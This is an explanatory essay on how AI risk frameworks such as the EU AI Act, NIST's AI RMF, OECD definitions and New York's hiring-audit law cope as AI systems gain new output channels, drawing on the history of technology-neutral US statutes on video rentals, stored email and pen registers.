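# Drafting AI risk frameworks that hold up when systems gain new output channels

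## What an output channel is, and which parts of a risk framework depend on it

An AI risk framework is a law, standard, guidance document or company policy that sets out which risks from artificial intelligence an organisation must find and manage, and how. Governments and international bodies wrote the first general frameworks around 2019, when a typical AI system returned a score or a recommendation and a person decided what to do with it. Since then developers have built systems that write text, operate other software and drive machines. Some frameworks still worked for these newer systems, but others either did not cover them or had requirements that made little sense for what they did.

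Wording is part of the explanation. A technology-neutral rule is written in terms of functions, uses or effects and names no technique or product, while a technology-specific rule applies to a named technology, such as generative AI or humanoid robots. Drafters faced this choice before modern AI, and legal scholars have long disagreed about it.

### Four output channels

An output channel is a route by which an AI system affects the world. A standard 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig used a similar idea, defining an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it "through effectors". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) starts from that definition and others like it, and treats efficacy, a system's power to affect its environment, as separate from autonomy. A payment program that needs a clerk's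 approval for every transfer has very little autonomy, but it still has an output channel to the bank account.

Four channels account for most of the changes since 2019. The oldest is predictions and decisions, such as a credit score, an image label or a ranking of job applicants. Generated content is text, images, sound or program code that the system composes for someone to use. A tool call is a command that other software carries out, such as a search, a payment or the deletion of a file. Physical movement is the motion of a machine the system controls.

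A language model that calls tools still produces only text. The developer of the surrounding software gives the model a list of commands and a format for writing them. When the model's output contains a command in that format, the software runs it and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next step. So someone can open a new channel without changing the model, for example by connecting the model to a payment service.

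*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine, choosing the stock and setting the prices. In the first trial, Claude offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. A later version of the system, at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, lost over $1,000 and ordered live fish. The fish order went to a supplier, but the delivery offer remained text because the system had no body.

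The boundaries between channels are sometimes unclear. An email that the system drafts and a clerk reads and sends is generated content, but it becomes a tool call once the system can send it without the clerk.

### The parts of a framework

Many of the examples here come from the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 general law on AI, and three of its terms recur throughout. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition, defines a provider as the party that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is a party that uses the system professionally. The intended purpose is the use that the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.

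A framework's definition of what it regulates can leave out a new kind of output if it lists specific ones. New York City Council's *NYC Local Law 144*, on software for hiring and promotion, covers a computational process that "issues simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation". A program that writes a page of prose about each candidate without giving a score may or may not fall under those words. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), voluntary guidance from the US standards agency, refers to outputs "such as predictions, recommendations, or decisions". That list, adapted partly from a 2019 OECD definition, doesn't mention content, though the AI Act's list does. But the words "such as" keep NIST's list open, so the omission matters less than the word "simplified" can in New York's law.

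A framework's **scope** defines whose conduct and which uses it governs. The New York law applies only where software substantially assists or replaces a person's judgement. New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) limits that phrase to three situations: the employer relies on the simplified output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. In all three, the employer has a score and decides how to use it. A system that interviews applicants by chat and books the next meeting itself may never give the employer a score to consider, although the department does treat software that screens résumés and schedules interviews as covered.

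**Risk classes and thresholds.** The AI Act's heaviest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, and a system's class depends mostly on its area of use. In *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), Nannini, Smith and colleagues compare two agents with the same architecture. One screens CVs and is high-risk, while the other summarises meeting notes and carries only transparency duties. A new output channel alone may therefore not change a system's class. General-purpose agents can be harder to classify. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, finds that their intended purpose can be hard to discern. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 that would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless the provider consistently rules out high-risk uses in all its documents.

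Numerical thresholds can also miss a new channel. The Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many tasks and that developers can build into many systems) poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Connecting the finished model to a bank doesn't change how many operations its training took. In such cases, the Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including tool use.

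**Duties.** Under *Article 14* in the Commission's edition, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output, "disregard, override or reverse" it, and halt the system with a stop button or similar. This is easy when the output is a score on a screen, but nobody can disregard an email that has already reached a supplier, and reversing a payment may depend on the bank. A stop button, though, is better suited to a machine than to a score. Article 15 adds a duty of accuracy, which Gardhouse and colleagues consider a poor fit for agents. They give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and must balance efficiency, equity and local priorities. No allocation is plainly correct, so there is no standard for measuring accuracy. These high-risk duties start to apply in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

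**Tests.** A test can depend on a channel even more tightly than a definition does. New York requires a yearly bias audit built on an impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If 40 of 100 Hispanic women get an interview, their selection rate is 40%. If the most selected group has a rate of 50%, their impact ratio is 40/50, or 0.8. For software that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Software that writes prose gives no scores, so there is no median to use. An auditor could still count who got an interview, but that count would measure the combined effect of the recruiter and the software.

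Drafters often put lists in an **annex** so that they can change them without touching the main text, and moving an entry can change which duties apply to a system. Annex III of the AI Act lists eight high-risk areas of use. Annex I lists product-safety laws in two sections, and the Act applies only in reduced form to products under Section B. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of the European Parliament and Council (2026) took effect and moved the EU's Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B. Lawmakers wanted to avoid overlaps between the two regimes, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. The main rules for AI in a machine are now in a different law, although the definition of an AI system did not change.

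**Supporting guidance** is the easiest part to update and has the least legal force. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, points out that the European Commission's guidelines on what counts as an AI system are not binding and will change as necessary. Guidance fails mostly by leaving things out. In April 2026, for example, Nannini and colleagues found no guidance from the Commission's AI Office specifically on agents or autonomous tool use. The Commission's short question-and-answer page, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, does confirm that the existing definitions cover agents, and it gives function calls, another name for tool calls, as an example of what agents do. But it describes the Commission's thinking as "only preliminary".

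### Gaps in coverage and misfits of duties

These failures are either gaps in coverage or misfits of duties. In a gap in coverage, the framework, or the part of it that contains the duties, does not cover the system. In a misfit of duties, the framework covers the system, but the required steps do little about the new danger or nobody can carry them out.

The distinction draws on *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007), which sorts the legal problems that follow technological change into four types: a need for special laws, uncertainty about how existing rules apply, rules that cover too much or too little, and rules whose justification has disappeared. One illustration is a ban on vehicles in a park. An imaginary "hover car" that flies above the park may escape the ban despite its noise and fumes, which is a gap in coverage. An imaginary "bubble car" that makes no noise and bounces harmlessly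 off whatever it hits is still banned, though banning it no longer serves any purpose. A misfit of duties is often closer to this loss of justification. For example, a duty to review outputs depends on some time passing between an output and its effect, and a tool call can remove that time.

A drafter can close a gap by widening the definition, the scope or an annex, but doing this for a misfit makes the problem worse because it brings more systems under an unsuitable duty. Misfits are also harder to notice from outside, since companies may keep filing the required paperwork.

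### A warehouse assistant in four steps

In a hypothetical example, a software firm sells an assistant to a warehouse company, and the assistant gains one output channel after another over several years. Two versions of a clause impose the same duty on the provider.

A technology-neutral version would read, "The provider of an AI system that can influence people, property or contracts must build it so that a trained employee of the deployer can read each output and set it aside before it takes effect."

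A technology-specific version would read, "The provider of an automated ranking tool must build it so that a trained employee of the deployer can read each ranking and set it aside before it takes effect."

| What the assistant does | Neutral clause | Ranking-tool clause | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks suppliers | Covers it; the duty fits | Covers it; the duty fits | The software firm |
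| Writes emails to suppliers | Covers it; the duty fits, at a cost in time | Covers the rankings but not the emails | The software firm; nobody for the emails under the ranking-tool clause |
| Places orders through a tool | Covers it; the duty fits badly | Probably does not cover it | On paper the software firm, under the neutral clause only |
| Steers a forklift | Covers it; nobody can perform the duty | Does not cover it | Unclear under the neutral clause; nobody under the other |

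When the product ranks twelve suppliers, a buyer looks at the list and picks one, as both clauses require. Emails are more work to review, because a clerk who has to read two hundred drafts a day will start to skim, but the duty is workable as long as the clerk presses "send". The ranking-tool clause makes no one responsible for an email that promises the wrong price, even though it still covers the same product's rankings.

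Then the warehouse's own technicians connect the assistant to the purchasing software, and it begins to place forty orders an hour. The software firm could comply with the neutral clause by adding an approval button before every order, which would effectively ban unattended ordering. Some lawmakers might want that. If they do not, a spending limit, a list of approved suppliers and a right to cancel would control the risk better than reading each order. According to Nannini and colleagues, a draft European cybersecurity standard takes a similar approach to email assistants, which need permission to read messages but not to send or delete them. The neutral clause also puts the duty on the software firm, although the warehouse opened the channel. The assistant may still rank suppliers internally before it orders, and lawyers could argue either way about whether the ranking-tool clause covers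 a ranking that no one sees.

On the forklift, the assistant issues steering commands many times a second, so nobody can read them first. The neutral clause is neutral only in its definition, because its duty works for little besides rankings and drafts. A specific clause on driverless forklifts, with a top speed, a minimum distance from people and an emergency stop, would do more than the neutral clause for safety in the aisles, but it would not cover the orders.

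The AI Act's definition covers the assistant at every step. But none of the eight areas in Annex III is about buying goods for a warehouse, so the orders bring no high-risk duties. They also don't change who is responsible, because under *Article 25* in the Commission's edition, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose becomes its provider only if the change makes the system high-risk.

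*Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that the separation of provider and deployer "collapses" when a deployer takes a freely available model, runs it in a loop and connects it to a live database. This overstates the problem for a company that builds such a system for its own use and under its own name, because the Act's definition already makes that company a provider. The argument is stronger for the warehouse, which bought a finished product and added one connection.

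The forklift example also involves a different law, the Machinery Regulation. Under the Act, steering software counts as a safety component if its failure endangers people, and the 2026 amendment kept that part of the definition, according to the Future of Life Institute's annotated *Article 3*. But since the annex change, the Machinery Regulation has been the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). A gap in one law may therefore be harmless if another law covers the machine.

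### Ways to change the text

If the neutral clause belongs to voluntary guidance, its drafters can repair it by writing a profile, which applies a general framework to one sector, technology or use without changing the framework. They can also add suggested actions to a playbook, an online companion meant to be updated continually. A dated edition reissues the whole document under the year of its revision, so readers can tell how current it is.

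Legislators have other ways to keep laws current. In the EU, a delegated act lets the Commission change certain parts of a law, often an annex, without a full legislative procedure. A review clause requires someone to reassess the law by a set date, but the law stays in force whatever the review finds. A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. If the ranking-tool clause had one, it could lapse before a better rule replaced it.

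## Technology-neutral and technology-specific law before AI, 1986 to 2018

Telecommunications, copyright and privacy laws have long included clauses like the two written for the warehouse assistant. Many lawmakers came to treat neutral wording as the safe choice, but from about 2006 several legal scholars questioned whether it was. Two American statutes from the 1980s, one on video rentals and one on stored email, have been in force long enough to test the scholars' arguments.

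### Several meanings of one phrase

Technology neutrality entered EU law through telecommunications. Telephone calls, television and data had begun to travel over the same networks, and *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015) treats neutrality as a response to that convergence. *Directive 2002/21/EC* (2002) set up a common framework for electronic communications networks and services. Its Article 8 (*Policy objectives and regulatory principles*, 2007 in the UK's online edition) required national regulators to take "the utmost account of the desirability of making regulations technologically neutral". Regulators only had to weigh neutrality, and the preamble still allowed proportionate steps to promote particular services, such as digital television. A 2018 directive repealed the framework with effect from December 2020.

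Under the directive, neutral regulation neither imposes a particular type of technology nor discriminates in its favour. Kamecke and Koerber (2008) took this to mean that regulation may influence a market, but the market must determine which technologies succeed. On their reading, a rule's neutrality depends on its economic effects, so it can't be judged from the wording alone. For example, a noise limit that only electric motors could meet would favour them without naming them.

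Other legal scholars call a law "technology-neutral" if it is drafted by function or effect instead of by named technology. Paul Ohm's *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (Texas Law Review, 2010) uses the term this way. The practice is older than the EU directive. The US Copyright Act of 1976 covers copies made "by any method now known or later developed". Even a list of technologies can be neutral if it is long enough. The US anti-hacking statute defines a computer as an "electronic, magnetic, optical, electrochemical, or other high speed data processing device", and a federal appeals court read those words to include mobile phones and iPods.

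In *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (2007), Reed found that people used the term in several different senses. According to Ohm, Reed identified three aims behind it: future-proofing, equal treatment of online and offline activity, and encouraging people to adopt the regulated technology. Reed later separated equal treatment from neutrality, according to a review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell. Equal treatment means applying the same legal principles online and offline, while neutrality concerns the choice among rules for putting those principles into practice.

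These aims can conflict. Bennett Moses points out that junk faxes and junk emails impose different costs, so a fair law might restrict faxes more tightly, which would require naming them. A rule can also treat all of today's competing products fairly and still fail when a new kind of product appears.

### How technical change strains a law

The four types of problem in Bennett Moses's classification need different repairs, and neutral wording helps with only some of them.

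Sometimes a technology makes possible something that no rule addresses. Governments wrote traffic laws only after there were vehicles, and when in vitro fertilisation became possible, they had to decide whether to restrict it or make health insurers pay for it. They would have faced those choices even if older statutes had been worded more generally.

In other cases a rule exists, but it is unclear how to classify something new. When a divorced couple in Tennessee disagreed about what to do with their frozen embryos, the trial judge treated the embryos as children and gave custody to the wife. An appeals court then ordered joint control, and the state's Supreme Court held that the embryos were neither persons nor property. Careful definitions can prevent some of this uncertainty, but a lawmaker in 1800 had no reason to define "mother", because nobody could foresee that one woman might carry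 another's genetic child.

A rule can also have the wrong scope. US courts used to admit a business record without its author's testimony only if, among other conditions, it was the original entry or the first permanent copy. Computers constantly overwrite their records, so a printout failed that test even if it was reliable. Many courts changed the rule to admit printouts.

Obsolescence is different, because an obsolete rule may still be clear. Some American states protected open grazing by letting farmers claim for damage by cattle only if they had put up a proper fence. Barbed wire then made fencing cheap, farmers enclosed large tracts, and the statutes no longer kept the range open. The meaning of "fence" had not changed, so a more general word would not have helped. A rule can also become obsolete because people stop doing what it regulates, or because a new technology makes violations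 too hard to detect.

### The case for neutral rules and its limits

The main argument for technology-neutral law is that it lasts longer. Legislatures are slow, so a law about one device may soon be out of date. Supporters also argue that similar technologies deserve similar treatment. US intelligence officials relied on both points when they asked Congress to amend the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which set stricter rules for calls carried by wire than for calls carried by radio, including satellite. They said most overseas calls had moved from satellites to fibre-optic cable, so foreign suspects now had protection that Congress never meant to give them. Congress removed the distinction for foreign targets abroad, temporarily in 2007 and then in a new law in 2008.

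The history behind that request was disputed. Kate Martin and Lisa Graves of the Center for National Security Studies testified that undersea cables had carried international calls throughout the 1970s. David Kris, who later headed the Justice Department's national security division, also called the officials' account exaggerated. The 1978 Congress may therefore have had a reason to treat wire and radio differently. Ohm did not settle which account was right, but suggested that Congress may not have investigated the question properly because it trusted the principle of neutrality too much.

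The most obvious drawback of neutral wording is vagueness. Bennett Moses illustrates this with a rule that every vehicle must have anti-lock brakes. A more neutral rule would set a maximum stopping distance on a wet road and allow any braking system that met it. But that rule would be unfair to a future car that stops slowly and avoids collisions by radar. Only a rule such as "All must act so as to preserve human life" would cover every future vehicle, and it would hardly change how anyone designs a car. The resulting advice is to write a rule around the most general goal that still works in practice. For some subjects that goal can be quite general. Limits on market power, for example, may apply well to industries that don't exist yet.

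Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, describes the same problem as a trade-off between a law that lasts and one that gives people enough certainty now. The suggested remedies include legislation at several levels, open-ended wording, and a mixture of abstract and concrete rules that is evaluated periodically. Uncertainty can be especially hard on small companies, which may not know what equipment would meet a performance standard. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* notes that some neutral rules address this by listing examples of compliant technologies.

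Over-breadth is harder to judge because it depends on what the law's supporters wanted. In 1994 Congress required telecommunications carriers to design their systems so that police could carry out lawful wiretaps. The hearings dealt almost entirely with digital telephone switches, but the text referred to carriers and their "equipment, facilities, or services". In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission applied the law to broadband and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary network. Libraries and universities objected, but a federal appeals court upheld the decision. The Justice Department, which had asked for the change, saw it as the law keeping up with technology. Ohm objects that the law no longer rested on the evidence Congress had heard. The neutral wording also didn't prevent a dispute over classification, because the statute exempted "information services"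 and opponents argued that broadband was one.

Vague wording also gives power to whoever interprets it. Bennett Moses largely welcomes this. A legislature can authorise an agency to regulate the safe design of vehicles, and an agency with technical experts can usually update its rules faster than the legislature can. Judges can help by interpreting a rule according to its purpose. Bennett Moses also relied on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which US courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, so US agencies now have less power to settle what unclear statutes mean.

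Ohm opposes delegation in surveillance law because it gives the decision to the executive branch, which carries out the surveillance. This is compatible with much of what Bennett Moses recommends, because an intelligence agency gains from interpreting its own powers broadly, unlike a vehicle-safety agency, which gains nothing from bad brakes.

Scholars also disagree about whether neutral or specific laws do more to protect established companies. In *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, Greenberg (2016) criticised the neutral approach of US copyright law, arguing, in Linford's (2016) summary, that so-called neutrality favours incumbents over innovators. Greenberg proposed specific technology categories, which an agency would help to keep current, and a compulsory licence for anything that fits none of them. The licence would protect a newcomer from a court order that could end its business,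 without exempting it completely from liability. Linford replied in *Improving Technology Neutrality Through Compulsory Licensing*, accepting much of this but blaming some of the errors on courts that did not follow the neutral approach.

Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that large technology companies are likely to shape any law written for their products, and that legislators cannot gather the information they would need to write one well. Dickinson would leave most new problems to the general law of contract, fraud and injury, which judges adapt case by case. Bennett Moses agrees that judge-made law can be more flexible than statutes, but warns that it can also become rigid.

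### Specific laws as technology sunsets

Ohm argues that technology-specific laws make legislatures return to a subject, because a law that names a technology loses its force as people move to something else. He calls this a "technology sunset" and considers it better timed than an ordinary sunset clause. The date in an ordinary clause may come too early, when there is nothing new to discuss, or too late, when the law has been out of date for years.

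The main example is the Pen Register Act of 1986, which governs how officials collect the numbers a person calls, but not the content of the calls. It originally covered a device that identifies "the numbers dialed or otherwise transmitted" on a telephone line. This wording still worked for cordless and mobile phones, so Congress did not have to change it. It did not fit email or web browsing, so Congress had to decide whether to apply the same rule to the internet. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 extended the rule by replacing the original wording with "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information".

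Ohm compares this with fixed expiry dates. A four-year sunset would have expired in 1990, when little had changed. A ten-year sunset would have expired in 1996, which was probably too soon, and not again until 2006. The share of American households with internet access at home rose from 18% in 1997 to 41.5% in 2000, so 2001 looks like a good time for a review.

Ohm argues that neutral background rules would fill the potentially dangerous gap left by an expired surveillance law. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and uncertainty about how it applies makes government lawyers cautious. Telephone and internet companies are cautious too, since customers may sue them for helping with an unauthorised search. Ohm therefore relies on neutral law to back up specific law, much as Koops mixes abstract and concrete rules.

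A technology-specific law also has to name its technology at the right level of generality. When Congress worried about Carnivore, an FBI tool for monitoring internet traffic, one law required reports on the "DCS 1000 program", the tool's later name. Ohm considers that term too narrow and "software" far too broad, and suggests "packet-capture device". The rule of thumb is to use a term one or two steps more general than the most specific description.

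One objection to Ohm is that legislatures often revisit laws too late or not at all. Bennett Moses gives the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which compensated copyright owners for digital copying when people copied onto digital tapes. Copying then moved to the internet, which the Act did not cover, so the Act remained in force but did little for copyright owners.

Even the pen-register example is weaker than it first appears. Ohm acknowledges that Congress refused the Justice Department's first requests and acted only after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Ohm believes Congress had deliberated fully by then, but it passed the PATRIOT Act less than seven weeks after 11 September, so the attacks may explain the timing better than the old wording does. And because the new definition is neutral, Congress won't have to revisit it when the next technology arrives.

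When the pen-register wording became outdated, the government lost access to information it wanted and kept asking Congress for a change. But companies gain when a law that restrains them becomes outdated, and the people it protected may have no comparable lobby. Ohm wrote only about surveillance, and his argument may not carry over well to rules for private business.

### Video tapes "or similar audio visual materials"

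In 1987 a Washington newspaper published a list of videos rented by the family of Robert Bork, then a Supreme Court nominee. Congress responded with the Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988. The Act prohibits a "video tape service provider" from knowingly disclosing which videos an identifiable customer has requested or obtained, with exceptions such as the customer's consent. The definition of a provider covers any business that rents, sells or delivers "prerecorded video cassette tapes or similar audio visual materials".

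Users of the streaming service Hulu later sued under the Act, alleging that Hulu had passed their viewing choices to other companies. Hulu argued that the Act did not cover streaming. In August 2012 Laurel Beeler, a federal magistrate judge in California, rejected that argument in *In re Hulu Privacy Litigation*. Beeler reasoned that the word "materials" can include electronic content, and that a Senate report on the 1988 bill showed that Congress wanted to protect viewing choices whatever the format.

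The last four words of the definition made the cassette an example of a wider class. If Congress had stopped at "video cassette tapes", the Act would not even have covered DVDs. The word "delivery" helped the Act cover streaming services, which need not rent or sell anyone an object. The duty also suited streaming, because a company can keep a customer's choices private however the film arrives.

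Two other terms in the Act are more neutral than "video cassette tapes" but caused more disagreement. The Act protects "personally identifiable information", which in a 1988 video shop would normally have included the customer's name. Streaming services and apps often send device numbers instead. In 2016 one federal appeals court held that a phone's identifier and location, together with the titles of the videos watched, could identify a person. Another held the same year that the Act covers only information that would let an ordinary person identify the viewer, which excluded internet addresses and similar codes. Appeals courts also disagreed about whether someone who downloads a free app is a "subscriber".

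The Act originally required written consent at the time of each disclosure, which made it hard for Netflix to let American customers share their viewing automatically on Facebook. Netflix lobbied for a change, and an amendment signed in January 2013 let customers consent online up to two years in advance but left the reference to cassettes as it was.

### Email older than 180 days

The Stored Communications Act was part of the same 1986 package as the original pen-register definition. It names no product, and its main terms, such as "electronic communication" and "electronic storage", can describe modern webmail as well as the dial-up systems of the time. But the Act made protection depend on a message's age. Investigators needed a warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause, to obtain an email that a provider had stored for 180 days or less. For older messages they could use a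 subpoena, which usually needs no judge's approval, or a court order based on a weaker showing. Either method required them to notify the customer, though they could often delay the notice.

This made some sense in 1986. Storage was expensive, and users typically downloaded their messages to their own computers. A message still on the provider's machine after six months looked abandoned, or like an ordinary business record in someone else's hands. Then storage became cheap. In 2004 Google launched Gmail with a gigabyte of free space, when rival services offered a few megabytes. People began to keep years of correspondence online, so the rule gave weaker protection to most of a typical mailbox.

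The phrase "one hundred and eighty days" caused this result. Cheap storage had removed the rule's justification, as barbed wire did for the grazing statutes, so the rule was obsolete in Bennett Moses's terms. Broader definitions would not have helped, since the Act already covered the emails. A technology sunset could not have worked either, because it depends on the new technology falling outside the text, and the text still applied.

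The term "electronic storage" was also ambiguous. The Act defined it as temporary storage on the way to delivery, or storage for backup. In 2004, a federal appeals court held that an email the user had read and left on the server could count as a backup. The Justice Department disagreed, and under its reading such an email could lose the warrant protection as soon as someone opened it, whatever its age.

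A background rule eventually repaired some of the damage, as Ohm's theory would predict. In *United States v. Warshak* (December 2010), investigators had obtained about 27,000 of a businessman's emails without a warrant. A federal appeals court held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in email stored with a commercial provider, and that the Act was unconstitutional to the extent that it let the government take such email without a warrant. The ruling came 24 years after the Act and bound courts in only four states. It did little for the defendant, because the court let prosecutors use the emails after finding that the agents had relied on the statute in good faith. Large email companies then began to demand warrants nationwide, which fits Ohm's expectation that companies will be cautious.

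Congress had several chances to remove the 180-day rule. In November 2012 a Senate committee added a warrant requirement for all stored email to the bill that contained Netflix's amendment, but the final version kept only Netflix's amendment. In 2013 a Justice Department official told Congress that there was no principled basis for treating older email differently. The House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 for a warrant requirement in 2016, but the Senate never voted on it. One obstacle was opposition from civil regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which can issue subpoenas but cannot obtain criminal warrants. In March 2018 Congress amended the Act to settle whether American companies must hand over data they store abroad, but again left the 180-day rule in place.

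## From predictions to generated content: the OECD, the EU and NIST, 2019 to 2024

The Stored Communications Act went out of date because of a rule about the age of messages, although its definitions still covered modern email. The first draft of the EU's AI Act had a similar weakness. Its definition of an AI system already covered software that writes text when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but its main duties depended on the provider's intended use, and a chatbot has no particular use. EU legislators responded by adding a chapter on general-purpose models. The OECD changed its definition of an AI system, while NIST left its framework unchanged and published a supplement.

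### Five definitions of an AI system

The OECD adopted its Recommendation on AI in May 2019. The Recommendation is not binding, but G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from it a month later, and other drafters borrowed its wording. According to the OECD's *What is AI?*, member countries decided to define an "AI system" rather than AI in general because a system is more tangible for policymakers. They revised the definition in November 2023.

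The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act states the aim of making the definition of AI "as technology neutral and future proof as possible". The Commission nevertheless attached a list of techniques to provide legal certainty. Software counted as AI only if its developer had used a listed technique and it could generate the kinds of output the definition described.

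| Text | Outputs | Environments | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "real or virtual environments" | No list |
| European Commission proposal, April 2021 | "outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "the environments they interact with" | An annex lists machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based methods, and statistical, search and optimisation methods |
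| NIST framework 1.0, January 2023 | "outputs such as predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "real or virtual environments" | No list |
| OECD, November 2023 | "outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | "physical or virtual environments" | No list |
| Final AI Act, 2024 | Same as the OECD in 2023 | Same as the OECD in 2023 | No list in the definition, though the preamble mentions machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches |

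The OECD's 2019 list includes only predictions, recommendations and decisions, and a poem or a page of program code is not obviously any of these. A lawyer could argue that a language model's text consists of predictions because the model writes by predicting one word after another. But that argument depends on how the software works internally, which a functional definition is supposed to make irrelevant.

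The words "such as" keep NIST's list open, much as "or similar audio visual materials" did for the American video rental law. NIST's definition covers a chatbot because a paragraph of text is an output that can influence its reader. Besides the OECD's text, NIST used ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 international standard on AI terminology. That standard includes content in its list of outputs, but NIST left the word out of its definition.

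The word "content" first appeared in the EU text, in April 2021, about 19 months before ChatGPT. The Commission's drafters may have been thinking of deepfakes, because the proposal also required labels on realistic artificial images, audio and video. NIST published its framework on 26 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT appeared, but NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021) records that the agency had released both public drafts for comment in 2022. The OECD added the word on 8 November 2023 to keep its text technically accurate, "including with respect to generative AI", according to its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The final AI Act closely followed the OECD's new wording.

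None of the five lists mentions a command to other software or the movement of a machine. Drafters relied on "such as" and on the words about environments to cover those. The OECD's change from "real" to "physical" helps a little, because "real or virtual" could wrongly suggest that effects inside a computer are not real. Under the new wording, the loss of a deleted customer database is as real as a broken machine.

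Another change the OECD made in 2023 may have mattered as much for language models as adding the word "content". It replaced "human-defined objectives" in the 2019 definition with "explicit or implicit objectives". The OECD explains that developers train large language models to imitate human language and may not know what objectives are implicit in the training data. Under the old wording, a developer could have argued that nobody had defined the objective behind a particular answer.

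The list of techniques was the most technology-specific part of the Commission's definition. Under the proposal, the Commission could update the list, but only by adding techniques similar to those already on it. According to *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation* (Ojanen, European Journal of Risk Regulation, 2025), the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the AI industry wanted a narrower definition built around machine learning, while civil society groups wanted a broad one. The final Act dropped the annex that contained the list. Generative AI played little part in that decision, because the list already included machine learning "using a wide variety of methods including deep learning", which covers the models behind ChatGPT.

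### Why naming content was not enough

A definition determines whether a law can apply to a system. The Commission's proposal would have imposed few or no duties for most systems that met its definition, because it reserved the heavy duties for high-risk systems. It classified those systems by intended purpose, an idea from existing product-safety law. Nearly every entry in its Annex III refers to AI "intended to be used" for some task, such as screening job applications or assessing students.

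This works well for a program that ranks job applicants. Its provider advertises it for recruitment, so it is high-risk and the provider must document it, test its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. An employer could get much the same ranking by pasting forty CVs into a chatbot and asking for the best five. The proposal's definition included chatbots, but there was a gap in coverage because the chatbot's developer never offered it for recruitment. That developer's clearest duty would have been to tell people that they were dealing with an AI system.

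Under the proposal, a software firm that built a recruitment product on someone else's model would have owed the full set of duties, because the product had a high-risk purpose. Annex IV required the firm to describe the training data where relevant, including where it came from and how it was selected and labelled. But a firm that rents access to a model over the internet has never seen the training data and cannot describe it.

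Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, trace this problem to how companies build the two kinds of system. The developer of a predictive model knows its purpose and often works with the customer, while the developer of a generative model sells something that other firms adapt and may be unable to foresee the final use. Several firms may change the model before it reaches a user, which makes it hard to tell whose work caused a particular harm.

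Testing has the same difficulty. To test a credit-scoring model, an evaluator sets aside some past loans, has the model predict which borrowers defaulted and compares the predictions with what happened. The target is clear, the range of inputs is known and another evaluator can repeat the test. Wang and Barocas argue that generative models have none of these advantages. Developers train these models to learn general patterns in data, so evaluators fall back on sets of exam-like questions, which may be a poor guide to how a model will perform in a hiring department. Small changes in instructions or later training can also change the results. The Commission's proposal required a level of accuracy appropriate to a system's intended purpose, and without a stated purpose there is no obvious way to decide what that level is.

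Even the proposal's rule about generated content left out text. Article 52 required users to disclose that they had artificially generated or altered "image, audio or video content" if it could falsely appear authentic. A company would have had to label a faked recording of a politician's speech that it published, but not an invented newspaper report of the same speech. The final Act requires providers to mark synthetic text in a machine-detectable form. It also requires deployers to disclose AI-written text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

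To deal with new risks, the Commission had given itself the power to add systems to Annex III, but only if their intended use fell within one of eight existing areas, such as education, employment or policing. This power was written for new uses of AI, so it could not cover general-purpose models, which have no fixed use and do not belong to any of those areas.

Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the Act when ChatGPT became popular, so they could change its structure before adopting it. If they had finished in the autumn of 2022, the EU would have needed a full amending law to make the same changes.

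### The chapter on general-purpose models

In November 2021 the Council's presidency circulated a compromise text with a separate provision on general-purpose systems, which mostly exempted them. The Council's agreed position of December 2022 would instead have applied some high-risk duties to these systems, leaving the details to a later measure. ChatGPT had come out the week before. Its popularity surprised EU legislators in 2023, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). In June of that year, the Parliament proposed duties for developers of "foundation models", however the models were eventually used. The Council and Parliament reached a compromise in December 2023.

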